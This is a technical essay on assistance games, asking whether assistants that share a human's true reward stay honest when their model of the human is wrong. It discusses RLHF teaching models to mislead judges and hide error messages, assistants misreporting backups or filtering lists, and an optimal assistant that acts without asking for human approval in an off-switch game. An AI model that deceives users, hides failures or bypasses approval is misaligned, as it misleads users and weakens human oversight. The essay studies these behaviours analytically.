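# Whether assistance games stay honest when the assistant's model of the human is wrong

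## Assistance games and the claim that they remove the incentive to deceive

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who share a goal that only the person knows. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its best-known form, which many researchers call CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching their behaviour. The model was motivated by an old problem, which is that it is hard to tell machines what to do. For example, if a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. In an assistance game, nobody writes down a fixed goal for the assistant, which starts out uncertain and learns what the person wants.

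A system that learns to please human judges can gain by fooling them. Advocates of assistance games argue that an assistant that shares the person's real goal has nothing to gain from deceiving that person. How far this holds depends on what the assistant assumes about the person, and some of those assumptions will be false.

### The game

Formally, an assistance game consists of:

- a set of states S that the world can be in;
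- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the assistant, A^A;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^A) giving the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, the facts about what the human wants;
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^A; θ), the same for both players;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each θ before play begins;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

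The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. They then receive the same reward, and both aim to maximize the discounted sum of rewards.

Saying that the assistant "receives" the reward is a little misleading, because the reward determines how well the assistant has done but the assistant never observes it. In the 2016 definition, the assistant's policy, its rule for choosing actions, takes only the history of states and actions as input. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the assistant does see the reward after each round. It can then check its guesses against results, while the standard assistant can learn about the reward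 only from the human's behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

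Now the human makes two paperclips. If the robot began with every θ equally likely and assumes she simply made what she likes better, it concludes that θ is above 0.5. The average over that range is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. If her θ is 0.52, this is a small mistake, because she gets 46.8 instead of the 50 she would have got from the mixed batch. If she knows how the robot interprets her choice, she can prevent the mistake by making one of each. She then loses 0.04 on her own two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's batch. But if some humans choose with the robot in mind, the robot's inference from two paperclips is no longer quite right.

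What the assistant infers from an action therefore depends on its human model, which is its assumption about how the human's actions depend on θ and on what she observes. One way to analyze the game is to choose both policies together and find the pair that earns the most reward, called the optimal policy pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Designers cannot program the human, though, so the other way is to fix a human model and compute the assistant's best response to it.

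Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that this second route turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent. The technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: planning when part of the state is out of sight. The human becomes part of the environment, θ becomes the part out of sight, and her actions become clues to it. After each one, the assistant revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

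new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(human's action | state, θ)

The last factor is the human model. The assistant relies only on this model and the prior to infer the human's wishes from what it sees.

### Choosing with errors

People do not always pick what they like best, and the usual way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality. It makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′; θ))

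Here Q(a; θ) is the value of option a to someone with parameters θ, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliable the person is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that as β approaches 0, the choice becomes uniformly random, and as β grows without limit, the person chooses only from the best options.

Someone who values coffee one unit above tea picks coffee 73% of the time when β = 1, 95% when β = 3, and 52%, close to chance, when β = 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the gap in value multiplied by β, so the model predicts few errors when the gap is large and many when the options are nearly equal.

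β also determines how much an assistant should infer from a choice. Suppose the assistant thinks a guest is equally likely to prefer coffee by one unit or tea by one unit, and then sees her take coffee. It should now be 73% sure that she prefers coffee if it assumes β = 1, and 95% sure if it assumes β = 3. If it assumes β = 1, it would have to see her choose coffee three times in a row to become 95% sure.

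Human error is different from error in the assistant's model of the human. If the guest really has β = 1, she makes a mistake about one time in four, and an assistant that assumes β = 1 models her correctly, so its 73% confidence is right. An assistant that assumes β = 3 for the same guest has a wrong model, and it reports 95% confidence in cases where it will be right 73% of the time. A theorem about human error therefore need not apply to errors in the assistant's model.

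### The honesty argument

Advocates of assistance games contrast them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. In RLHF, human raters judge a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs they approve of, so what counts is how good the work looks. In a podcast interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, a Berkeley researcher, gives the example of a boy who wants to go and play but whose parents want the house clean. The boy can sweep the dirt under the couch.

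For illustration, suppose a cleaning robot can either clean properly, which is worth 8 to the owner and looks like 8 to them, or push the dust under the couch, which is worth 3 but looks like 9 because the job took half the time. Training on the owner's approval favors hiding the dust. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the robot modeling the owner's mind, because trial and error will find whatever raises the score.

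There is experimental evidence that RLHF can teach models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The time limit probably made the judges easier to persuade, but raters in commercial training are often short of time too.

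In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff is the true reward, R(s, a^H, a^A; θ). If θ puts a value on a clean floor, dust under the couch lowers R whether or not the owner finds it. Fooling her earns the assistant 3, while cleaning earns it 8. Russell (2017) made an early form of this argument in *Provably Beneficial AI*, where he treats a reward signal as a human action that carries information about the true reward. A machine that seizes control of the signal loses that information and gains no reward. Laidlaw and colleagues state the conclusion most plainly, writing that assistance games "remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback.

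As a statement about the payoff this is correct. It leaves out a step, however, between the payoff and the behavior. The assistant has no access to the 8 and the 3. What it can calculate, for each action, is an average of the reward over all the θ it considers possible, weighted by its current beliefs:

Σ b(θ) R(s, a^H, a^A; θ)

The assistant forms its beliefs b(θ) from the prior and from the human's actions, which it interprets using its model of the human. Feedback such as a thank-you or a complaint no longer counts as reward, but it is still evidence of what the reward is. If the assistant interprets that evidence correctly, its estimate will be right on average and the argument holds. If the model leads it to misinterpret the evidence, an action could in principle look valuable to the assistant because of how the human reacts to it, and the argument as stated does not rule that out.

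Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained a Minecraft building assistant against a learned human model, call an accurate human model essential. They also sketch how to train language models this way. A simulated user would have a written task, and a separate language model would judge from the task description whether the conversation had accomplished it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly with the judge. They claim only that this design would leave "less incentive for deception", which seems more accurate than saying it removes the incentive. During training the designers know θ, because they wrote it, so the score can be close to the true one. With a real user nobody has written θ down, so the assistant has to rely on what it learned about interpreting the simulated user. The proposal was also some way from practical use. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference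 from Open-Ended Dialog*, also from 2025, reported that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. Its extension of the framework lets goals be open-ended, change over time and be written as ordinary sentences.

### Withholding information and deceiving

In the 2016 version of the game, both players see the whole state of the world, so the assistant can't hide any of it and there is almost nothing to analyze about honesty. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a version in which each player sees only part of the state. It adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that gives the probability of each observation, given the new state and both players' actions. Because the observations depend partly on the assistant's actions, the assistant can influence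 what the human sees.

Their central term is observation interference, which means that the assistant takes an action that gives the human less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. Because the effects and reward must be the same, the definition excludes trade-offs, such as skipping a progress report when writing it would delay urgent work.

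Suppose an assistant makes a backup every night, and the backup works on 80% of nights. The assistant can report truthfully, writing "done" or "failed", or it can write "done" every night regardless. Neither practice affects the backup. Writing "done" regardless is interference because that report can be produced from the truthful one, by ignoring what it says, but the truthful report can't be produced from it without knowing whether the backup worked.

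Deception means causing a person to hold a false belief in order to gain by it. Whether the word "done" creates a false belief depends on the reader, even if the assistant behaves the same way. An owner who knows that the assistant always writes "done" will correctly put the chance of a working backup at 80%. She has lost information but has not been misled. An owner who thinks the reports are truthful will be certain that the backup exists, and she will be wrong one night in five.

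Emmons and colleagues prove the general version of the first owner's case. If the assistant follows a fixed policy, and the human knows that policy and the rules of the game, she can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world, meaning that things to which she gives 80% will be true 80% of the time. The proof treats the assistant as part of the environment by adding its actions and observations to the state and its policy to the rules by which the state changes. The human then applies ordinary Bayesian inference to what she sees. The proof doesn't require the assistant's actions to be informative, so the result holds even when the assistant interferes with her observations. It also holds if the assistant changes between rounds, as long as the human knows the starting policy and the rule for updating it. Because the human's beliefs can stay calibrated, Emmons and colleagues use the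 term "interference" rather than "deception".

The human doesn't need to know the policy exactly, either; a calibrated prior over possible policies is enough. Suppose half of all backup assistants are truthful and half always write "done", and an owner knows this but not which kind she has. After the first "done", she should be 89% confident that the backup succeeded. That figure is right across all owners, but those whose assistants always write "done" are 9 points too confident. After ten nights of nothing but "done", she should be about 90% sure that her assistant always writes it, and her confidence in the latest backup should have dropped to about 82%.

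Ordinary users would find these conditions hard to meet. Few could describe the policy of a large neural network even roughly, and many will observe naively, the term Emmons and colleagues use for taking observations at face value, as if nobody had interfered with them. For these users, interference can become deception even though the assistant has not changed. Honesty in an assistance game therefore depends on both the assistant's model of the human and the human's model of the assistant, but the argument from the true reward includes neither. An assistant that shares the human's goal may also still interfere. Emmons and colleagues find cases where interference serves the human, and they prove theorems on when it is unnecessary.

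### Where the assistant's model can be wrong

A model is misspecified when it differs from the truth. In the strict sense, it is misspecified only when no setting of its parameters is true. The assistant's beliefs depend on assumptions about how the human chooses and what she knows when she chooses, and on a prior over what she might want. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right.

Errors about rationality are the most studied. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Rohin Shah, notes that one could code in exactly how people fall short of their goals, but nobody knows how they do. Choosing the wrong β is a mild version of this problem. A more serious version arises when the person doesn't yet know her own preferences. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in Filan's 2021 interview with him, imagines serving tea or coffee to someone from a society that has neither. If she picks coffee first,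 that is almost no evidence that she prefers it, but an assistant that assumes she knows her taste and only sometimes errs will keep bringing her coffee. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) formally studies this situation, in which a human learns what she likes only by trying things.

The assistant can also be wrong about what the person sees. The owner comes home, finds the living room tidy and thanks the robot, but she has not looked under the couch. A robot that assumes she has will treat her thanks as evidence that she does not mind dust there. It may make this mistake even if its model of how reliably she chooses is accurate.

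The effect of an error in the prior depends largely on whether the assistant gave the human's true preference too little probability or none. In the coffee example with β = 1, each cup of coffee the guest takes multiplies the odds that she prefers it by about 2.7. If the assistant's starting odds were too low by a factor of two, a single cup more than corrects the error. But if the assistant gave her true preference no probability, no number of cups will help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, which are zero. Hadfield-Menell's example is a social network that can measure how much people use the site but not how much they regret using it. When someone scrolls until two in the morning and wishes she had gone to bed, the system can attribute her behavior only to goals on its list, and the most likely of those is that she wanted to keep scrolling.

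## What is proved when the human plays optimally

The positive results of Emmons and colleagues concern optimal policy pairs, in which each policy is a best response to the other. The human therefore makes no mistakes and fully accounts for the assistant's behavior, and the assistant has a correct model of her. No case is more favorable to the honesty argument, yet even here the assistant sometimes does best by hiding things.

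### Turning the log back on

An assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off by default. The installation works half the time. The assistant can turn logging on before installing, so that the human sees a message reporting success or failure. Otherwise she sees nothing. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Not running it is worth 0.

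Without the log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she does better not to run it, which is worth 0. With the log, she runs it only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. So in the optimal pair, the assistant switches logging on, even though half the time this will reveal that its own installation failed. Installing silently counts as interference because it has the same effect on the machine as installing with logging, and anyone could turn the message into a blank screen by deleting it.

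Emmons and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 result by Lang and colleagues, which shows that RLHF can create an incentive to hide error messages because hiding them gets better feedback. In the assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by hiding the failure, and revealing it lets the human avoid a wasted experiment.

The log is worth less when failures are rare. If the installation worked 90% of the time, she would run the experiment even without a log and get 0.7 on average, compared with 0.9 with one. But the log's value is never negative, because she can always ignore it.

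### Why extra information does no harm

It is a classic theorem that better information never makes a single decision-maker's best available plan worse. Theorem 4.2 extends this result to assistance games in which the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human could work out from her own observations everything the assistant observes. Every such game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering actions and the human observes naively.

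The paper sketches a proof that starts from an optimal pair in which neither player randomizes. Such a pair always exists because the players share a payoff and forget nothing. Suppose the assistant takes an interfering action at some point. By definition, another action has the same effects and gives the human a better signal, and some rule F, possibly a random one, turns the better signal into the worse one. The proof has the assistant take that other action instead, while the human applies F to the signal herself and responds to the result as she would have before. For example, if the original action produced a log that was wrong one time in ten, she now reads a correct log but, one time in ten, acts as if it showed the opposite. Everything that happens in the world is as likely as before, so the new pair has the same expected payoff and is also optimal. Because the assistant has only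 finitely many actions, the replacements eventually end, leaving an optimal pair in which the assistant never interferes.

A sensible person would use the correct log. The pretence serves only to show that she can do at least as well as before. It creates a small technical problem, because she has to remember what she pretended to see, and policies in this model depend only on real observations and actions. Emmons and colleagues prove in a lemma that she can instead draw a pretended history at random at each step, with the right probabilities given her real one, and her behavior will be statistically the same as if she had remembered.

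The condition on private information is needed because the human has to know which noise to add. That depends on which interfering action the assistant would have taken, which depends on what the assistant has seen. If she can work out everything it has seen, she can simulate its old policy herself.

The argument also needs a condition on what the assistant sees, because the definitions compare two actions only by what the human sees. Suppose an assistant can scan a disk in two ways. The long scan puts a detailed report on the owner's screen and returns nothing to the assistant. The short scan shows both of them a single word, "healthy" or "faulty". The assistant must then decide whether to replace the disk, and the owner can't tell it what she has read. The short scan counts as interference, and the assistant has no private information, yet every optimal pair uses the short scan because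 the assistant would have to guess after the long one. An obvious repair is to treat two actions as equivalent only if the assistant's own observations also stay the same. The logging example doesn't need this condition, since the assistant has nothing left to do after the installation.

### Hiding software versions to help

When the assistant does have private information, hiding information can be the only way to play optimally. In the second example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Of the ten versions, some are available, and some are compatible with the other software on the machine. She can see only which versions are available, and the assistant can see only which are compatible. Before she sees the list, the assistant can remove any versions from it, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, only one of which removes nothing. It has no other way to communicate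 with her. She then picks a version, and both players get 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

In the formal version, every combination that includes at least one working version is equally likely. If the assistant leaves the list alone, the human can do no better than pick an available version at random, and she succeeds about 53% of the time. If it removes all the incompatible versions, any version left on the list works, so she always succeeds. Leaving the list alone is the only policy without interfering actions, so the assistant interferes in every optimal pair. More generally, by Proposition 4.4, there are games in which every optimal pair has the assistant taking interfering actions while the human observes and acts naively. Acting naively means choosing the action with the highest immediate reward, without using the choice to signal anything.

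In this pair, the human installs something that is on the list. She counts as observing naively because she would do the same if the list were complete. As with the nightly backup reports, whether she is deceived depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she thinks the list is complete, she will believe that the missing versions are unavailable, which is often false. The assistant is then deceiving her for her own good, since the false belief keeps her away from versions that would fail. It earns the same reward as it would if she knew about the filter.

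An outside observer would have trouble telling this filter from a harmful one. Emmons and colleagues point out that an imperfectly aligned assistant might interfere in ways that harm the user, and they suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. In this example, disclosure would do no harm, because a user who knew about the filter would still pick from the list.

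### Judging the whole policy

The filter leaves the human better informed about what matters, so it seems odd to say that it withholds information. Emmons and colleagues resolve this with a second definition of interference, which applies to policies instead of single actions.

Suppose the assistant removes versions 3 and 7. At the action level, this is compared with removing nothing, and it counts as interference because anyone with the full list could produce the shorter one by crossing out 3 and 7. But the assistant removes them only when they are incompatible, so a human who knows its policy can learn about compatibility from the versions that remain. She could not produce the filtered list from the full one without knowing which versions are compatible, and she could not recover the full list from the filtered one without knowing which of the missing versions were available. Each list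 carries information that the other lacks, so the filter does not interfere at the policy level.

A policy interferes at the policy level if, at some time step, the assistant could have followed a different rule with the same effects and immediate rewards that would have given the human a more informative signal. Theorem 4.7 covers every partially observable assistance game, with no condition on private information or communication. It guarantees an optimal pair in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level. (The repair needed for the disk scans applies here too.)

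The proof again replaces the assistant's rule with a more informative one, and the human adds the lost noise herself. But there are infinitely many randomized policies, so for each one there might always be another that is more informative. Emmons and colleagues solve this problem using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a set of probabilities p it equals −Σ p log₂ p, so an installation with a 50% chance of success has 1 bit of entropy, and a reliable log reduces that to 0. At each time step, they consider all the assistant's rules that belong to some optimal continuation and choose one that leaves the human with the least uncertainty about the state on average. Such a minimum exists because the set of these rules is closed and bounded and the uncertainty varies continuously. A more informative rule with the same effects would leave less uncertainty. By the replacement argument it would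 also be optimal, so it would already be in the set, which contradicts the choice of a rule that leaves the least uncertainty.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) contains a related result. In a game where the human can switch the assistant off, giving either player better observations never reduces the payoff from the best pair of strategies. The result needs a condition on what counts as "better", because adding noise to both players' observations can give one of them useful information about what the other has seen. The noise must therefore be independent for each player, apart from any shared randomness unrelated to the state.

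Theorem 4.7 is a weaker guarantee of honesty than it may seem. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a thermometer that shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has better hints about the temperature and can overwrite the display with any number. The policy that leaves the human best informed may be to replace every reading with the assistant's own estimate. Each replacement is interference at the action level, because a display that always showed the same number, such as 12, would carry no information. But the human learns more from the policy as a whole than from the original thermometer.

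A message's informativeness depends on what someone who knows the code could work out from it, not on whether it is true. An assistant that displayed −12 whenever its estimate was 12 would be just as informative as one that displayed 12. If a backup assistant wrote "failed" after every success and "done" after every failure, anyone could convert its reports into truthful ones and back, so it would not count as interfering even at the action level. This is harmless in an optimal pair, where the human knows the convention, but a user who took the reports literally would be wrong about the backup every night.

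### Telling her instead

Hiding incompatible versions is useful only because the assistant can't tell the human which ones they are. Theorem 4.5 covers games with a channel through which the assistant can send the human everything it observes, without the messages affecting the world or the reward. Every such game has an optimal pair in which the assistant takes no interfering actions and the human observes naively.

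In the proof, again a sketch, the assistant sends its full observations at every step and replaces each interfering action with a more informative one. The human can then work out what the old policy would have done and what she would have seen, so she can add the right noise, as in Theorem 4.2. In the software example, the assistant would show the full list and send ten more bits, one for each version, to mark which are compatible.

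The requirement that the channel carry everything may be important, to judge by the off-switch game. In one example from Garber and colleagues, the human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has written code to delete some files. The code is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. Running it has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

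| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. In the optimal pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, which earns 1.75 on average. Half the time, then, it acts without giving a perfectly rational human the chance to stop it. If it could tell her which code it had written, she could approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one player can communicate its entire observation, the other can make all the decisions with no loss in payoff. But they also find games in which a limited channel makes the optimal assistant defer less than it would with no channel. This result concerns deference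 rather than interference, but it is a reason not to assume that a narrow channel brings a proportionate share of a full channel's benefits.

Under Theorems 4.2 and 4.5, the human may still have to act non-naively, as when the woman with the office supplies made one paperclip and one staple to show the robot that she had no strong preference. Theorem 5.3 removes this need by adding a second free channel, from the human to the assistant. There is then an optimal pair in which the human is naive and assumes honesty, and the assistant does not interfere at either the action level or the policy level. The paper gives no proof, but the idea is fairly clear. Once each player has told the other everything it knows, neither has any reason to use actions as signals. Sharing everything also turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent, which is probably easier to solve.

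### Some optimal pair, but not every one

All four theorems have the form "there is an optimal pair in which the assistant does not interfere". They do not rule out other optimal pairs in which the assistant does interfere, and such pairs often exist.

If we change one payoff in the logging example so that running the experiment after a failed installation carries no penalty, the human runs it whatever the log contains. The average payoff is then 0.5 with or without logging. Theorem 4.2 still holds because the pair with logging is optimal, but the pair in which the assistant installs silently is optimal too. With the original payoffs, every optimal pair switched logging on because the message changed what the human did.

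Ties also occur at the policy level. Suppose the assistant with the software list removes the incompatible versions and also always removes version 1. The human installs something from the list if she can, and installs version 1 if the list is empty. They succeed every time, because an empty list means version 1 is the only one that works. The assistant's policy interferes at the policy level, since deleting version 1 from the ordinary filtered list would produce its list, yet the pair is optimal. Adding a channel does not eliminate such pairs. An assistant with a free channel could leave it unused, go on filtering the list, and still earn the maximum.

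The theorems show when an assistant has no need to interfere, but not that it will choose a policy without interference. If two policies earn the same reward, the choice depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. When policies tie, even a small error in the assistant's beliefs about the human can also make it prefer the one that interferes.

### What the human has to know and do

The proofs ask a great deal of the human. Taken together, they assume that:

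- her goal is the reward that both players receive, and she knows her own θ from the start;
- she knows the rules of the game, including how likely each state and observation is;
- she knows the assistant's policy, and can also work out what it would have done under the policy it replaced;
- she remembers everything she has seen and done;
- she does the Bayesian calculations without effort or error, and can randomize with exact probabilities;
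- she always takes a best action, which excludes a Boltzmann-rational human;
- she and the assistant settle on the same optimal pair when there are several;
- where there is a channel from the assistant, she reads and understands every message at no cost;
- for Theorem 5.3, she can also express everything relevant that she knows, including what she wants.

The assistant has the right prior and a correct model of the human's policy. A particular game may require much less than this. In the logging example, the human only has to read one message and believe it. In the software list example, she doesn't even need to know that the assistant is filtering.

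Settling on the same pair can be difficult because the optimal pairs in a game can rely on incompatible conventions. If the assistant always removes version 1 and nobody has told the human what an empty list means, she will be stuck whenever version 1 is the only one that works. The definition of an optimal pair assumes that the players agree on a convention and doesn't explain how they would reach that agreement.

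Finding an optimal pair is also NEXP-hard in general, as Emmons and colleagues note, so no method can be fast in every case. Even a simple repeated game, in which the human sees θ, acts, and the assistant responds, has 10²⁰ possible pairs when there are ten possible values of θ and ten actions for each player. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in such games no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward over many rounds, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few theorists expect. They also provide algorithms that achieve this fraction in the long run, but the human has to follow one of them herself, changing her policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

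These are worst-case results, and an easy game may have an optimal pair that is obvious to both players. If the players can't find an optimal pair, the theorems on interference do not apply directly. Emmons and colleagues think complexity could make interference either more or less likely, since in some games good honest policies are easy to find and good interfering ones are hard, while in others good interfering policies are the easy ones to find. A real version of the software list would probably be of the second kind. Checking ten versions for compatibility might take the assistant a lot of work, but it could then easily hide the incompatible ones.

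## Humans who make mistakes or answer at face value

When the human plays optimally, an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything from her. It may need to if she sometimes picks the worse option, or if she always picks what she likes best without considering what the assistant could learn from her choice. For both kinds of human, Emmons and colleagues describe games in which an assistant with a correct model of the human does best by interfering with what she sees. An assistant with a wrong model can interfere even when this doesn't help her.

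### The manual or the summary

A user is about to run a terminal command and has to add one of two flags, which change what the command does. One flag is better, but she doesn't know which. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her either the long manual page, which gives the exact value of each flag, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. Neither player has any private information. Showing the summary counts as interference because anyone could write it from the manual, but nobody could work out the manual's exact values from it.

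Someone who never errs takes the better flag in either case and gets 4 on average. This user is Boltzmann-rational. She takes the better flag with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in value as far as she knows it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. After reading the summary, she knows only that the better flag is worth 4 on average, so the gap is 4 and she earns

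4σ(4β)

After reading the manual, she faces a gap of 1 half the time and a gap of 7 the other half, so she earns

0.5σ(β) + 3.5σ(7β)

These formulas give the following averages:

| β | Summary | Manual | Better document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.523 | 3.709 | Manual |
| 1 | 3.928 | 3.862 | Summary |
| 3 | 4.000 | 3.976 | Summary |

The order flips near β = 0.77.

At β = 1, the summary helps because she takes more care over a small choice when she doesn't know that it is small. With the summary, she picks the wrong flag 1.8% of the time and loses 4 on average when she does, for an expected loss of 0.07. With the manual, she almost never errs when the gap is 7, but she errs 27% of the time when it is 1. Each of these errors loses only 1, but together they add 0.13 to her expected loss. At β = 0.5, she errs 12% of the time with the summary, and half of those mistakes lose 7. The manual would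 cut her error rate to 3% when the gap is 7, which would save her more than she would lose through extra mistakes when the gap is 1.

This generalizes to any choice between two options. With a gap of g, she gains gσ(βg) on average, a curve that bends upward while βg is below about 2.4 and downward above that. Telling her the size of the gap is therefore better if βg is below 2.4 for every gap she might face, and worse if it is always above 2.4. In the flags example, the manual is certain to be better when β is below 0.34 and the summary when β is above 2.4. Between those values, one has to calculate which is better.

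Emmons and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds at extreme values of β for any number of options. When β is small enough, more information never makes a single decision worse on average. When β is large enough, and the information can change how much better the best option is but not which option is best, the human does better without it. (The paper prints this second inequality the wrong way round, but the proof and the surrounding text support the direction given here.) Perhaps surprisingly, the careful user benefits from seeing less, but the benefit is small. At β = 3, the summary gains her 0.024 out of a possible 4.

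Proposition 6.3 extends the example to Boltzmann-rational humans with any β above 0. For each β, there is a game with no private information on either side in which the assistant's best policy interferes at both the action level and the policy level. The proof rescales the rewards in the example, since the human's choices depend only on β times the gap in value. For a user with β = 0.5, making the better flag worth 2 or 14 is enough. The proposition doesn't show that such games are common.

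The summary doesn't deceive the user, because its contents are true, she knows what it leaves out, and her beliefs stay calibrated. If she understood her own habits, she might well ask for it.

Whether real people would benefit depends on whether they err as the model assumes. Emmons and colleagues explain the example partly by saying that the manual is complicated and easy to misinterpret, but their formulas don't include its length or difficulty. The user in the model understands the manual perfectly, yet at β = 1 she can know for certain that flag 1 is better and still pick flag 2 more than a quarter of the time, because little is at stake.

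Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, put difficulty into the model explicitly. Their user accepts a proposal from an assistant with probability

σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

Here ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things for her, κ plays the role of β, and ρ g(d) is a penalty that grows with d, the distance between the proposal and what she has now. Because she can't easily check a sweeping rewrite of her code, she may reject one she would have liked and accept a small patch that is worth less. So a simpler offer can do more good than a better but more complex one with this user too, and the reason is much closer to the everyday complaint that manuals are too long.

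Information can also hurt people whose errors don't come from Boltzmann noise. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that an agent who always prefers more information, and can always exploit it in some decision, must update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. That result is about people who misinterpret what they learn, whereas the user in the flags example interprets it correctly and then chooses badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) splits the effect of an AI's information on a person into what an ideal decision-maker could gain from it and a penalty for how the person uses it. When the penalty exceeds the gain, she does worse than she would alone. In the flags example, an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from having the manual instead of the summary, so only the difference in the user's mistakes matters.

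An assistant that knows how someone errs can sometimes help without hiding anything. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a robot that hands objects to people who take whatever grip is comfortable at first, even if they will have to twist their arm to put the object down. The robot holds the object so that the most comfortable initial grip also works well for putting it down.

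### An assistant with the wrong β

In all of these results the assistant knows β. Emmons and colleagues don't analyze what happens when the assistant has the wrong value. The losses below are calculated from their formulas and don't appear in the paper.

Suppose the assistant assumes β = 1 but the user has β = 0.5. It shows her the summary and expects her to earn 3.928. She earns 3.523 but would have earned 3.709 with the manual, so she loses about 0.19 because the assistant overestimated β. If the assistant instead assumes β = 0.5 and the true value is 1, it gives her the manual, which is more open than is best for her, and she loses 0.07.

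In practice, an assistant is quite likely to assume that β = 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work on learning rewards often used this value because it left β out of the formula. They also point out that β should vary with the task, since answering a comparison question, for example, may be much easier than demonstrating a skill. β matters only in combination with the size of the rewards, so an assistant can make the same mistake by misjudging the stakes. If it knows that her β is 0.5 but thinks the flags matter twice as much to her as they do, it will withhold the manual just as if it had assumed β = 1.

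The assistant that withholds also risks a larger loss. Always showing the summary can leave the user as much as 0.34 worse off, when β is about 0.25, while always showing the manual never leaves her more than 0.09 worse off. An assistant that is unsure about β should therefore lean towards the manual. For instance, if it thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, it should expect her to earn 3.79 with the manual and 3.73 with the summary.

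Ghosal and colleagues recommend similar caution in a different problem, where a robot learns a reward from human feedback. They advise erring toward a low β, because overestimating it did more harm in their simulations than underestimating it. Overestimating β makes the robot overconfident, as in the coffee example. Underestimating it is safer because, when the person makes no mistakes, her true reward still fits her choices at least as well as any other.

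The finding that a more reliable user should get less information has a parallel in economics. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) studies a sender who decides what to reveal to a Boltzmann-rational receiver. When the sender wants the same action whatever the facts are, as an advertiser wants a sale, the best scheme reveals less to a more rational receiver. If such a sender doesn't know β, it can use the best scheme for a perfectly rational receiver and still get at least half the payoff it could have got by knowing β. If the sender's payoff also depends on the facts, no scheme can guarantee any fixed fraction. I would not carry these guarantees over to assistance games, because the paper's sender never loses when the receiver takes one particular action, whereas the assistant wants whichever flag is better for the user.

 

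Sometimes no value of β describes the human correctly. Suppose a user slips 2% of the time, however much is at stake. She earns 4 × 0.98 = 3.92 with either document, so hiding the manual gains her nothing. If an assistant with a Boltzmann model had watched her choose from summaries, it would estimate her β at about 0.97. It would then hide the manual to prevent a loss of 0.06 that the manual would not cause.

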